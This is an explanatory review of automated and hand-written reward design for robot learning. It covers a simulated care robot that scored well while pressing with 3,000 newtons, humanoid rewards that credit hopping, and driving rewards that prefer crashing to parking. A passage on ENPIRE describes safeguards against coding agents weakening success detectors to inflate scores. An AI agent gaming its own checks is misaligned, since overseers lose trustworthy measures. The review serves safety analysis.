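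CARD distinguishes runs only by whether they completed the task, so it can't detect a dangerous success such as the violent handover in the cup example. If the failed run in that example is an arm that waits for 4 seconds and hands over nothing, earning −1 point per second, both handovers earn more than the failed run under all three of the example's reward functions. All three would therefore pass CARD's test, including the one with no force penalty.

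Labelling the violent handover as a failure would not be enough on its own, because the test averages reward over time. With the stronger of the two force penalties, the gentle handover correctly earns more in total, 6 points against 3, but it takes four times as long, so it averages only 1.5 points per second against 3. The test would therefore reject a reward that favours the right movement. Sun and colleagues have good reason to average over time, because failed runs often last longer and can accumulate more reward by continuing. A version of the test for safety would have to compare total rewards, or compare runs of similar length.

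The 80% threshold would also need to change. Misranking a fifth of the comparisons may be acceptable when the worst result is a wasted training run, but the misranked runs could be the ones where the robot hits somebody.

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, test candidate rewards by copying a partly trained policy, briefly training each copy with a different reward and comparing the results on a common measure of success. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a cabinet, the ranking of the rewards was unreliable while the policy was still weak, because an early policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards differ.

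The same probably holds for dangerous behaviour. If a policy can't yet bring the cup near a person, a reviewer can't tell from watching it whether the reward favours a violent handover. A reviewer who tests a reward with a brief training run should start from a policy that can already do most of the task, or wait until a new policy can.

Wu and colleagues also found that changing rewards during training can help. With a set of three hand-designed rewards, starting with an easier one and then switching raised the peak success score from 0.215 to 0.389, averaged over eight runs. A longer warm-up before the switch raised it only to 0.233, and the best schedule differed between sets of rewards. If developers switch rewards during training, reviewing only the final reward function won't be enough, because habits learned under the first reward may persist. The experiments measured task success,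 not safety, so they don't show whether unsafe habits persist.

### Automated research on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) moved the whole cycle of trial and revision onto physical robots. It used eight stations, each with two robot arms and its own coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs with little supervision. The agents trained policies for tasks such as inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating graphics cards in a motherboard and cutting zip ties.

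The reward in this system is a success detector, a program that outputs 1 if the task is complete and 0 otherwise. People supply a few minutes of recordings labelled as successes or failures and specify how accurate and fast the detector must be, and the coding agent then writes the detector. For pin insertion, one agent combined the pin's visual alignment, its depth in the hole and an estimate of the contact force. For zip ties, the detector checks two camera views, because from one angle a strap can appear to pass through the fastener when it doesn't.

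Two precautions make it harder for an agent to improve its score by weakening the test. An agent writing the zip-tie detector can't train on the recordings set aside for testing or change how the accuracy is calculated. The agents that train the policies can't alter a finished detector. Otherwise, an agent told to maximise the success rate could make the detector count some failed attempts as successes.

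A reward of 1 or 0 does not favor gentle movement, so safety depends on limits outside the reward. If an arm leaves its permitted region or exceeds a motion limit, the run ends at once and counts as a failure. The grippers also have a torque limit, so a bad grasp makes the motor stall instead of crushing the part. Xiao and colleagues consider this essential because the robots work unattended. The gripper limit controls how hard the fingers squeeze but not necessarily how hard the arm pushes, so a reviewer would want to know the limits on both. The agents also help write the code that enforces the safety boundaries, and people assess the result before policy training begins. That code needs at least as careful a review as the detector.

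Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a run as successful if the robot completes the task within a fixed number of retries, in this case eight. If the attempts were independent, a policy that succeeded only about four times in ten would reach 99% under this rule. The real attempts aren't independent, because the robot can respond to what went wrong, and the researchers deliberately include recovery in their measure. Failed attempts also matter for a safety review, because the robot may press a misaligned pin against a part in each one, and the success rate doesn't show how many there were or how hard the robot pressed.

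## A simulated care robot that scored well while pressing too hard

In October 2026 researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic published *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which compares Eureka with similar methods and examines how their high-scoring policies behave. One of these policies controlled a simulated robot arm that scratches a patient's itch. The policy scored well, but at one point the robot pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

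The researchers built BIRD, a benchmark that runs methods of automated reward design under the same training conditions. They compared six published methods, including Eureka and CARD, on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote all the rewards. Five methods produced eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, while CARD tried one at a time. The tasks came from four collections: Meta-World (robot arms that press buttons or open drawers), Gym MuJoCo (simple machines that hop, swim or balance), Assistax (care robots) and HumanoidBench (a humanoid that walks or crawls).

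Each task in the collection has a handwritten reference reward. The language model was not given this reward, but in the care and humanoid tasks, Eureka and three other methods used it to rank policies and decide which generated reward to keep. Of the remaining two methods, RDA relied on ratings from a vision-language model, which interprets images, and CARD didn't rank its rewards. A weakness in the reference reward could therefore affect which policies the first four methods selected, even though those policies were trained on other rewards.

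One method, REvolve, scored highest on three of the four collections, and the others were hard to tell apart. None of the six methods completed the care and humanoid tasks both reliably and naturally. The researchers also developed two new methods, which ranked first and second overall but did not do so either.

### What the scratching reward leaves out

Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025), in *Assistax*, describe the scratching task. The robot has to bring a tool to a target on the patient's right arm, press with 3 newtons and move the tool at 0.1 metres per second. Their paper gives the reward at each step as

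exp(−d² / 0.1) + 4 × N × (v / 0.1) × exp(−v / 0.1) × (f / 3) × exp(−f / 3)

where d is the distance from the tool to the target in metres, v is the tool's speed and f is the contact force. N is 1 when the tool is within 10 centimetres of the target and 0 otherwise.

The first part rewards reaching the target. The second rewards scratching and is largest at exactly the intended force and speed. Too much force shrinks the second part towards zero but never makes it negative. For a tool that is on the target and moving at the right speed, the formula gives these values:

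| Contact force | Reward for reaching | Reward for scratching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 N | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 N | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 6 N | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 15 N | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 30 N | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 N | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Above about 30 newtons, the reward no longer depends on how hard the robot presses. A robot that presses with 3,000 newtons gets the same reward as one that holds the tool at the target without touching the patient. A reviewer could have calculated this from the reward function before anyone trained a policy.

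Long runs make the problem worse. A perfect run of 1,000 steps would earn about 1,541 points under this formula, and one step at 3,000 newtons would reduce that by 0.54 points, or less than 0.04%. A brief but dangerous press would therefore hardly affect a policy's ranking if the robot scratched correctly for the rest of the run.

Hinckeldey and colleagues list a maximum of 1,000 points for the task, which the reaching term alone can earn. On that scale, a robot that kept the tool on the target and never scratched could earn the full 1,000 points. The BIRD researchers say their scratching policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward, but they don't specify which maximum they used. They also list a control cost among the Assistax reward terms, which the formula above doesn't include. Such a term usually penalises large motor commands, so it might discourage forceful movement in general,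 but it isn't tied to the force on the patient.

Assistax includes the contact force among the robot's sensor readings, but the reward gave the policy only a weak incentive to respond to it. Assistax normally trains the simulated patient's movements alongside the robot's with the same reward, so the patient had no stronger incentive to avoid a hard press. The patient can learn to raise an arm to make scratching easier, but nothing in the reward represents pain.

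### An optional reward for the patient's preferences

Assistax also has an optional preference reward for how the robot carries out the task. By default, a contact force between 1.5 and 3.5 newtons earns full credit, and the credit falls along a bell curve outside that range. It is about 4% of the maximum at 5 newtons and practically zero at 10.

The BIRD researchers report that the scratching policy scored poorly on this preference reward, so checking it would have given some warning. That warning would have been hard to interpret, because a robot that never touches the patient also gets about 4% of the credit for force. The preference reward subtracts points only for repeatedly making new contact, a deduction Hinckeldey and colleagues included to discourage poking, so it cannot subtract points for pressing too hard.

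In Assistive Gym, the older simulator that inspired Assistax, the human preference reward is part of the total at every step, according to *DynaMITE-RL* (2024). Making it optional lets someone train or evaluate a care robot without it. Hinckeldey and colleagues found no meaningful difference in normalised performance between training with and without preference rewards, so including them doesn't necessarily make the tasks harder to learn. Including them would strengthen the incentive to use about the right force, but still wouldn't distinguish a slightly heavy touch from a dangerous one.

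### How 3,000 newtons compares with contact limits

ISO/TS 15066 is a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that work close to people. Its contact limits are guidance, not a formal requirement, because they are in an annex that ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* labels "informative". DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German accident insurers' association, lists the limits, which are twice as high for a brief impact as for clamping, in which the person can't move away.

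| Part of the body | Clamping limit | Brief-impact limit | 3,000 N as a multiple of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 N | 300 N | 20 and 10 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 N | 320 N | 19 and 9 |

The simulated force was roughly 9 to 20 times the limit, depending on where the tool pressed and whether the arm could move away. It was 1,000 times the force the task required.

The BIRD researchers cite the specification to support their statement that such a force would cause severe pain. But according to DGUV, the specification's force limits come from a review of 180 publications and correspond to injuries below the lowest level of a standard injury scale. The limits therefore show that 3,000 newtons is far too much, but not how badly it would hurt or injure someone.

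Pressure has separate limits, based on tests of when 100 people began to feel pain. These matter for a scratching tool because its tip may be small. The pressure limit for the forearm muscle is 180 newtons per square centimetre. A tip of half a square centimetre, pressing evenly, would reach that limit at 90 newtons, well below the force limit of 160 newtons. A reward or test that measures only total force could therefore allow a painful scratch.

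ISO 10218-2:2025 now contains force and pressure limits for contact between people and robots, according to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes the 2025 revision as incorporating ISO/TS 15066, which was previously separate, though ISO (2025) still lists ISO/TS 15066 as a complementary document. The multiples above use the 2016 values, so anyone working to the newer standard would need to repeat the comparison with its table.

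Neither document was written for care robots. DGUV's guide excludes service and medical robots, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical uses and personal healthcare from the new standard's scope. The limits are a useful comparison, but a robot that stayed within them could still be unsafe for a frail patient.

The simulated force is also uncertain. Assistax represents bodies as simple rigid shapes to run faster, and Hinckeldey and colleagues acknowledge that soft bodies would be better for care tasks. Rigid objects can produce very high momentary forces when they collide, whereas skin and muscle would absorb some of the impact, so the peak force on a real arm might be much lower. The BIRD researchers report one such rollout and don't say how long the press lasted or what share of policies exceeded the limits, so their result shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is.

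A weak safety term might not have prevented it. If the reference reward had deducted 0.01 points for every newton above 150, the step at 3,000 newtons would have lost 28.5 points, less than 2% of the 1,541 available. A policy with that fault could still have ranked first by scratching slightly better during the other 999 steps. Rejecting every policy whose peak force exceeds a chosen limit would avoid this trade-off.

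### Why hopping can count as walking

The same study found a related problem with humanoid robots. Two of its authors watched clips of 67 learned policies for walking and crawling. They rated how natural the movement looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected a robot to do the task. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the movements were frantic flailing.

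To check whether this happened only with reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backwards, and the other made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies.

The formula for walking explains much of this. Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *HumanoidBench*, define the reward at each step as the product of four factors:

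R = height × upright × effort × speed

| Factor | Condition for full credit | Effect of doing badly |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Head at least 1.65 metres above the ground | Falls as the head gets lower |
| Upright | Torso within about 26 degrees of vertical | Falls gradually, reaching the end of its margin only when the torso is upside down |
| Effort | No motor effort | Never falls below 0.8 |
| Speed | At least 1 metre per second forwards | Falls as the robot slows down |

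The formula has no terms for legs, feet or arms. A hop that keeps the head high, the torso upright and the body moving forwards scores as high as a walk that takes the same effort. The task description asks for a speed close to 1 metre per second, but any faster speed also gets full credit under the formula.

Violent movement also lowers the score too little to prevent the robot from passing. A robot that used its motors as violently as possible but met the other three conditions would still earn 0.8 points per step, or 800 over a full run, which is above the 700 points that count as success in this benchmark.

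A reviewer who relied on the paper's appendix might have missed that the backward hop could score well. The main text defines walking speed in a fixed direction, while the appendix defines it relative to the robot's body. Under the appendix's definition, a robot hopping backwards would have negative speed and earn little reward. The hand-written policy's high score suggests that the code uses a fixed direction. Running a backward hop through the reward code would show which definition it uses.

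Rocking is easier to explain with the reward for crawling, although the BIRD researchers don't state which task their rocking policy was for. Inside the tunnel, the crawling reward is a weighted sum:

R = 0.1 × effort + 0.25 × height + 0.25 × orientation + 0.4 × speed

A robot that holds a perfect crawling posture without moving earns close to 0.6 points per step from the first three terms. If it rocks back and forth, it earns extra points while moving forwards and loses none while moving back, because the speed term can't be negative. Moving forwards at 1 metre per second or more for half the steps would add an average of 0.2 points per step, for a total of about 800 points without any net forward movement.

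The threshold for a high score may also have been low. When comparing humanoid scores with human ratings, the researchers divided the reward by 700. If they measured the 75% threshold on the same scale, it was 525 points, and a robot that held the crawling posture without moving could pass it with about 600.

A steady but odd gait might be harmless, while a humanoid that flails its arms beside a person could injure them. Neither formula distinguishes these cases, because neither measures arm speed or whether the arms could hit someone. The ratings came from only two people, but 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips were the lowest possible, and they were highly confident in every rating.

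Comparing a generated reward with the reference reward might not reveal such problems either. For the Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo tasks, the researchers measured how similarly the two rewards ranked behaviour and found almost no relationship between that similarity and the trained policy's score. They compared the rewards in situations that a competent policy encounters, so they could have missed differences in dangerous situations that such a policy never gets into.

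### What people can judge from video

Watching the robot can reveal that a score is misleading, as it would have with the backward hop, but it works less well when the danger is an invisible force. For the full rating study, the same two authors watched 257 clips from 22 tasks, one of which was not part of the comparison of methods. They rated how completely the robot had done each task, without knowing which method had produced the clip.

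The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings and scores put the clips in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship between them.

| Task collection | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
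| Assistax | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

People can easily see whether a robot has pressed a button or opened a drawer, which probably explains the close agreement on Meta-World. In Assistax, the raters scored the robot more generously than the benchmark did. The arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but from the camera distance the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the target, let alone whether it was pressing with 3 newtons or 3,000.

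The low correlation on HumanoidBench probably has a different cause. People rated the rewarded movements lower than the benchmark did because they didn't regard them as walking or crawling. Here the human ratings seem closer to what a designer would want, and the reward seems to be at fault. We can't tell from a low correlation alone whether to distrust the human ratings or the benchmark score.

The exact figures are uncertain. With only five Assistax tasks, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.76. Both raters knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people would be. On the clips they both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83, but their naturalness ratings at only 0.54. People may therefore agree on whether a robot finished a task but disagree about whether it did so acceptably.

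The raters also stated how confident they were. Their high-confidence ratings were closest to the benchmark scores, but their low-confidence ratings were no further away than their medium-confidence ones, and the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Rechecking only the clips that left a rater unsure would therefore be a weak safeguard, especially since a rater can be confident about a press that only looks gentle.

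### What a model judge misses

Some methods replace the human viewer with a vision-language model. RDA uses one to rate each policy, and in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* this model was Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the rewards. The researchers inspected the clips and found that the model had scored some in which the camera's view hid the outcome it was supposed to assess. They then rendered those clips again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which could lead to wrong scores even when the view was clear.

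The judge received 20 evenly spaced images from each rollout, or one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step Assistax run. A violent press lasting a single step would have only a 2% chance of appearing in an image, and even then the image would show little about the force.

On low-scoring policies, the model's ratings were about as close to the benchmark scores as the human ratings were. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark scores by about 0.42 on average, and the human ratings by about 0.23. This comparison treats the benchmark score as correct, which is doubtful for the humanoid tasks, and the uncertainty is large. If the pattern holds, the model is less accurate on the policies a developer is most likely to keep.

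The researchers recommend giving a model judge the measurements it needs, such as the robot's speed when the task is about speed. Their own video-judged method, ERA-U, already includes readings of the robot's state, but it didn't produce reliable and natural behaviour in the care and humanoid tasks. For a care robot, the readings would have to include the highest contact force at any step, because an average over the run, or a reading taken only when the camera records an image, could miss the same brief press that the reward and the video missed.

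## Eight checks applied to published reward functions for driving

A few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the flaw in the scratching reward before anyone trained a policy on it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight such checks in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* and applied them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of the nine rewards they could test gave a higher score to a drive that ended in a crash than to staying parked.

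Their review covers 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. It includes all 13 papers they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six from venues that specialise in driving. They examined ten of the 19 closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run, so they usually wrote to the authors for the missing details.

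| Check | What a reviewer asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Disagreement with human preference | Does a run that people agree is worse score higher? | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Wrong risk tolerance | At what crash rate does driving still score as well as staying put? | Too high in 9 of 9 |
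| 4. Learnable loophole | Does the reward encourage a bad habit seen in trained policies? | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Did the designers adjust the reward until training worked? | 8 of 8 whose authors described the process |
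| 8. Incomplete description | Does the paper omit part of the problem it sets the policy? | 9 of 10 |

A reward function that fails any of the first five checks has a flaw, while failing one of the last three is only a warning. When Knox and colleagues first published the checks in 2021, they treated missing attributes as a warning too.

### Rewards for a way of driving

Reward shaping can speed up learning, but it can also change which policy scores best. One of the driving rewards subtracts points for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. Another penalises having the turn signal on. A third adds 0.5 points for overtaking a vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. At one lane change per overtake, 40 overtakes offset the penalty for one collision.

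Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged. One method rewards the policy for getting closer to the goal and deducts the same amount when it moves away, so going back and forth earns nothing. The reward for the arm among pillars, described earlier, lacks this property. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or guaranteed that it left the best policy unchanged, and only two acknowledged using shaping.

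"Unsafe" in this check means that the shaping may change the best policy, not that it will hurt anyone. A shaping term can even protect a robot. The upright-posture reward for DeepMind's football robots would fail the check because it rewards a way of moving, but the researchers added it because leaning made the real robots fall. Deciding what counts as shaping also takes judgement. One of the two arguable cases is a reward for keeping to the right-hand lane, which some US states require by law.

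### A crash or a parked car

For the second check, a reviewer picks two runs that people would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. These are their estimates for four of the seven rewards that got the order wrong:

| Reward function | Deduction for the collision | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed trip |
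|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA driving simulator, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City routes with a motion planner, 2020 | 50 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City routes with traffic lights, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |

The deductions for collisions are tiny compared with what the car earns by driving. The CARLA reward measures damage from 0 to 1 and gives 1 point per metre of progress. Wrecking the car deducts 0.00002 points, which the car earns back by moving 0.02 millimetres. In the roundabout reward, the car earns about 5 points for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed, and the collision penalty equals what it earns in two-tenths of a second. The reward for city routes with a motion planner deducts 50 points for a collision, the same as for running out of time.

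A completed trip still scores about two to three times as much as a crash in all four cases, so failing this check doesn't mean that training will produce a car that crashes on purpose. The flaw matters when the policy can't finish the trip safely, for example in heavy fog. Setting off would then score higher than staying put, even if a crash were certain.

The returns depend on assumptions, such as a route of 1 kilometre where a paper gave no length. Knox and colleagues also ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. They print every calculation, so readers can change the assumptions. The gaps in the table are too wide for modest changes to reverse the order.

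### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Two rewards passed the second check because they scored the parked car above the crash. The third check asks how likely a crash can be before driving scores worse, on average, than staying parked. If p is the probability of completing the trip, the two options are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives the indifference point:

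p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(completed) − G(crash))

One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues, in which a car learned to cross an intersection. The reward subtracts 0.01 points for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, and the run times out after 20 seconds.

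| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 10 steps × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |
| Parked | 100 steps × −0.01 | −1.0 |
| Completed crossing | 20 steps × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |

This gives p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 9.1 / 10.9, about 0.835. Driving scores at least as well as staying put if the car crashes in no more than 16.5% of attempts, about one in six.

To compare this with human drivers, Knox and colleagues convert it into distance. At the indifference point the car completes p / (1 − p), or about 5.06, crossings for every crash, and it also covers half a crossing on the attempt that fails. A crossing is about 20 metres long:

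(5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 km ≈ 0.11 km per crash

The other reward, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive that steers through crowds, penalises faster collisions more heavily. Its indifference point is p = 0.9617, or 1.02 km per crash. This value of p follows from a crash return of about −2,342, calculated using the reward as defined in the appendix. The same appendix lists the crash return as −515.71, which would give a different p.

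For a human benchmark, the researchers took the US rate of police-reported crashes for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the effect of being drunk. This gave roughly 2,000 km per crash for drunk teenagers, compared with about 75,000 km for sober ones. None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenagers. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, would favour driving over parking for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk teenagers.

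The comparison is rough. Intersections and crowds are harder than an average kilometre of road, and police records miss many minor collisions. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, which shouldn't be held to road-safety standards. But these differences don't come close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

The same arithmetic shows how large the penalty would have to be. For the intersection reward, it is

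penalty = 0.9 + 1.8 × completed crossings per crash

A car that crashed once every 2,000 km would complete about 100,000 crossings per collision, so the penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10. To match the sober teenager's crash rate, the penalty would have to be nearly 7 million points.

A high collision penalty can discourage a robot from exploring, and a driving policy might learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the driving improves. They didn't test either approach. If the penalty rises during training, a reviewer would need to check the whole schedule and confirm that training reached the full value.

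The indifference point is also a poor guide to how a good driver would behave under the reward, because a policy that rarely crashes is far from that point. For such a policy, the trade-off between safety and speed matters more. In the intersection reward, crossing one second faster earns 0.05 points, and crashing instead of completing the crossing loses 10.9. A crash therefore lowers the total reward as much as 218 seconds of delay, and a competent policy would earn more by saving one second per crossing if that caused fewer than one extra crash in 218 crossings.

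Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money to make such exchange rates easier to judge. Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. A weight of −10 for a crash looks unremarkable, but a reviewer would probably object to seeing a crash valued at less than four minutes of somebody's time.

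### Loopholes and missing outcomes

In the classic reward loophole, a vehicle drives in circles because it earns the same progress reward on every lap. To test for a loophole, a reviewer takes a recorded run with the unwanted behaviour, changes it just enough to remove that behaviour and calculates both returns. If the original run has the higher return, the reward probably encourages the behaviour. This check needs a trained policy to observe, unlike the comparison of a crash with a parked car.

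The driving papers contained no blatant loopholes, perhaps because any that existed were fixed during development. A subtler one appeared in the racing game paper, where the reward fell as the car moved away from the middle of the track. The paper reports that its cars stayed near the middle even where another line would have been faster.

To look for missing attributes, Knox and colleagues listed eight things that matter in driving: progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside. All ten reward functions left out at least one. A car rewarded for progress but not for comfort, for example, may accelerate and brake harshly. Deciding whether a reward function covers an attribute is subjective, since a penalty on acceleration might count as covering both fuel and comfort.

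An omission can also be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. One reward for highway driving has no collision term, apparently because collisions couldn't occur in that simulation. If somebody reused this reward in a simulator with realistic traffic, a crash would incur no direct penalty.

Adding the missing term isn't always simple. An obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, gives the same average score to a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, even though most passengers would prefer the second.

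### Three warning signs

Redundant terms make a reward harder to interpret. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, both count damage to the car, and a reviewer can't tell the total penalty for a crash from either weight alone.

An incomplete description can omit something as important as the discount factor. The reward in *CIRL*, one of the ten papers, adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour at every 0.1-second step and subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or pedestrian. The discount factor is 0.9 per step, so a penalty three seconds away counts for 0.9³⁰ × 100, or about 4 points, while a single step at 60 km/h adds 60. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same penalty would count for about 74 points. A reviewer with only the reward formula couldn't tell which discount factor applied.

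All eight teams that described how they designed their rewards used trial and error. Eureka automates much the same procedure. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward designed this way may work only under the conditions in which the designers tested it. They make an exception for when watching a policy teaches the designers something new about what they want. DeepMind's penalty on knee torque fits that exception, because the broken gears revealed a problem that the original reward had ignored.

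### Rewards that suit only one learning algorithm

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) used a simple grid game, with food in one corner and water in another, to measure how badly this can go wrong. The agent scores a point for each step when it isn't hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward function for this game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

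The researchers trained agents on 5,196 of these reward functions and ranked them by how well the agents did at the game. They then changed either the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes the policy, and ranked the functions again. The correlation between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Agents trained on one of the reward functions stayed fed for an average of 47 of the 200 steps in a run when the discount factor was 0.8, but for only 6 when it was 0.99.

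Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Across four algorithms and 107 reward functions written by people, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the most extreme reward function, agents averaged 46 steps under one algorithm and almost none under another. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 30 new agents for each algorithm, the averages were about 28 and 3 steps, so the original gap was partly due to chance.

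They also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the game. Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that was wrong for at least one layout of the grid, so even the policy that scored highest on it would play badly there. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning they had abandoned a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

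"Clearly better" meant an average of four more steps without hunger per run. This is a low threshold, but some gaps were much larger. One participant abandoned a reward function that averaged 28 steps with a standard algorithm and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

The wrong rewards often arose because participants scored each situation by how good it was. Most participants did this, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and 1 for being neither. Under these sensible-looking rewards, the best-scoring policy stays at the water and never eats, because it collects 0.3 points on most steps there, while a trip to the food risks a long spell at −1.

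A reviewer can catch that mistake by adding up the rewards for a whole run. A reviewer can't tell from the four numbers which algorithm they suit, so the only way to detect overfitting is to train again with another algorithm or other settings. If a robotics team changes either after a review, its earlier test results may no longer apply. Booth and colleagues measured success at one small game, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to robots and don't show how often a change of algorithm makes a safe policy dangerous.

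### Why passing the checks proves little

A reviewer might hope that a reward with no visible flaws is safe to optimise. Skalse and colleagues show that this guarantee is almost never available. They compare a true reward, which captures everything the designer wants, with a proxy, the simpler reward that the robot trains on. The pair is hackable if two policies π and π′ exist that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

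J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are a policy's average returns under the two rewards. In the example described earlier, the owner cares equally about the attic, bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic is hackable. If the robot can't partly clean a room, adding the same reward for the bedroom makes the proxy unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner.

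Ignoring differences in importance can be safe or unsafe, depending on how large the differences are. Suppose a robot's proxy reward is 1 point for each room it cleans, but the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the kitchen is the one worth 2. The proxy gives a higher score to cleaning the other two rooms than to cleaning only the kitchen, which is correct because those two are worth 2.5 together. If the kitchen were worth 3, the proxy scores would be the same, but the ranking would be wrong because the kitchen alone would be worth more than the other two rooms.

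The safe cases disappear once the robot can act with some probability. Under the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom, a robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 point and is worth 1 to the owner. A robot that cleans the attic nine times out of ten and always cleans the kitchen earns only 0.9 points but is worth 1.9, so the proxy ranks the less valuable robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the robot may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The result still holds when only policies that score close to the best are considered. This is because a policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the rewards. Unless the two rewards agree on every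 comparison between policies, some small change in behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

Safer proxies exist when the robot must choose from a finite list of policies. The proof also assumes a finite number of situations and actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a robot whose joints move continuously. But nobody has written down a complete reward for driving, and a reviewer should expect any practical one to rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. A reviewer who fails to find such a pair has only weak evidence that none exists.

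The theorem doesn't establish how much harm the wrong ranking would do. The two policies may differ only trivially, or training may never produce policies like them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the known examples of reward hacking as typically harmless.

### Stronger training finds more flaws

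Whether a policy exploits a flaw in its reward depends partly on how capable the policy is. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to an epidemic, giving insulin and playing a video game. They trained policies on each flawed reward, varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the results with the true reward. In five of the nine cases, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those five, the decline came suddenly at a certain size.

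In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the merging cars, so the highway traffic flowed freely but the stopped cars never arrived.

A simple calculation shows why this scored well. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If merging slows all ten to 20 metres per second, their average speed is 20. If the tenth car stops and the others travel at 25, the average is 22.5. A reviewer who thought to compare these two runs could have found the flaw on paper. Testing a small network would have shown sensible merging, so the reviewer might have approved the reward for a larger one.

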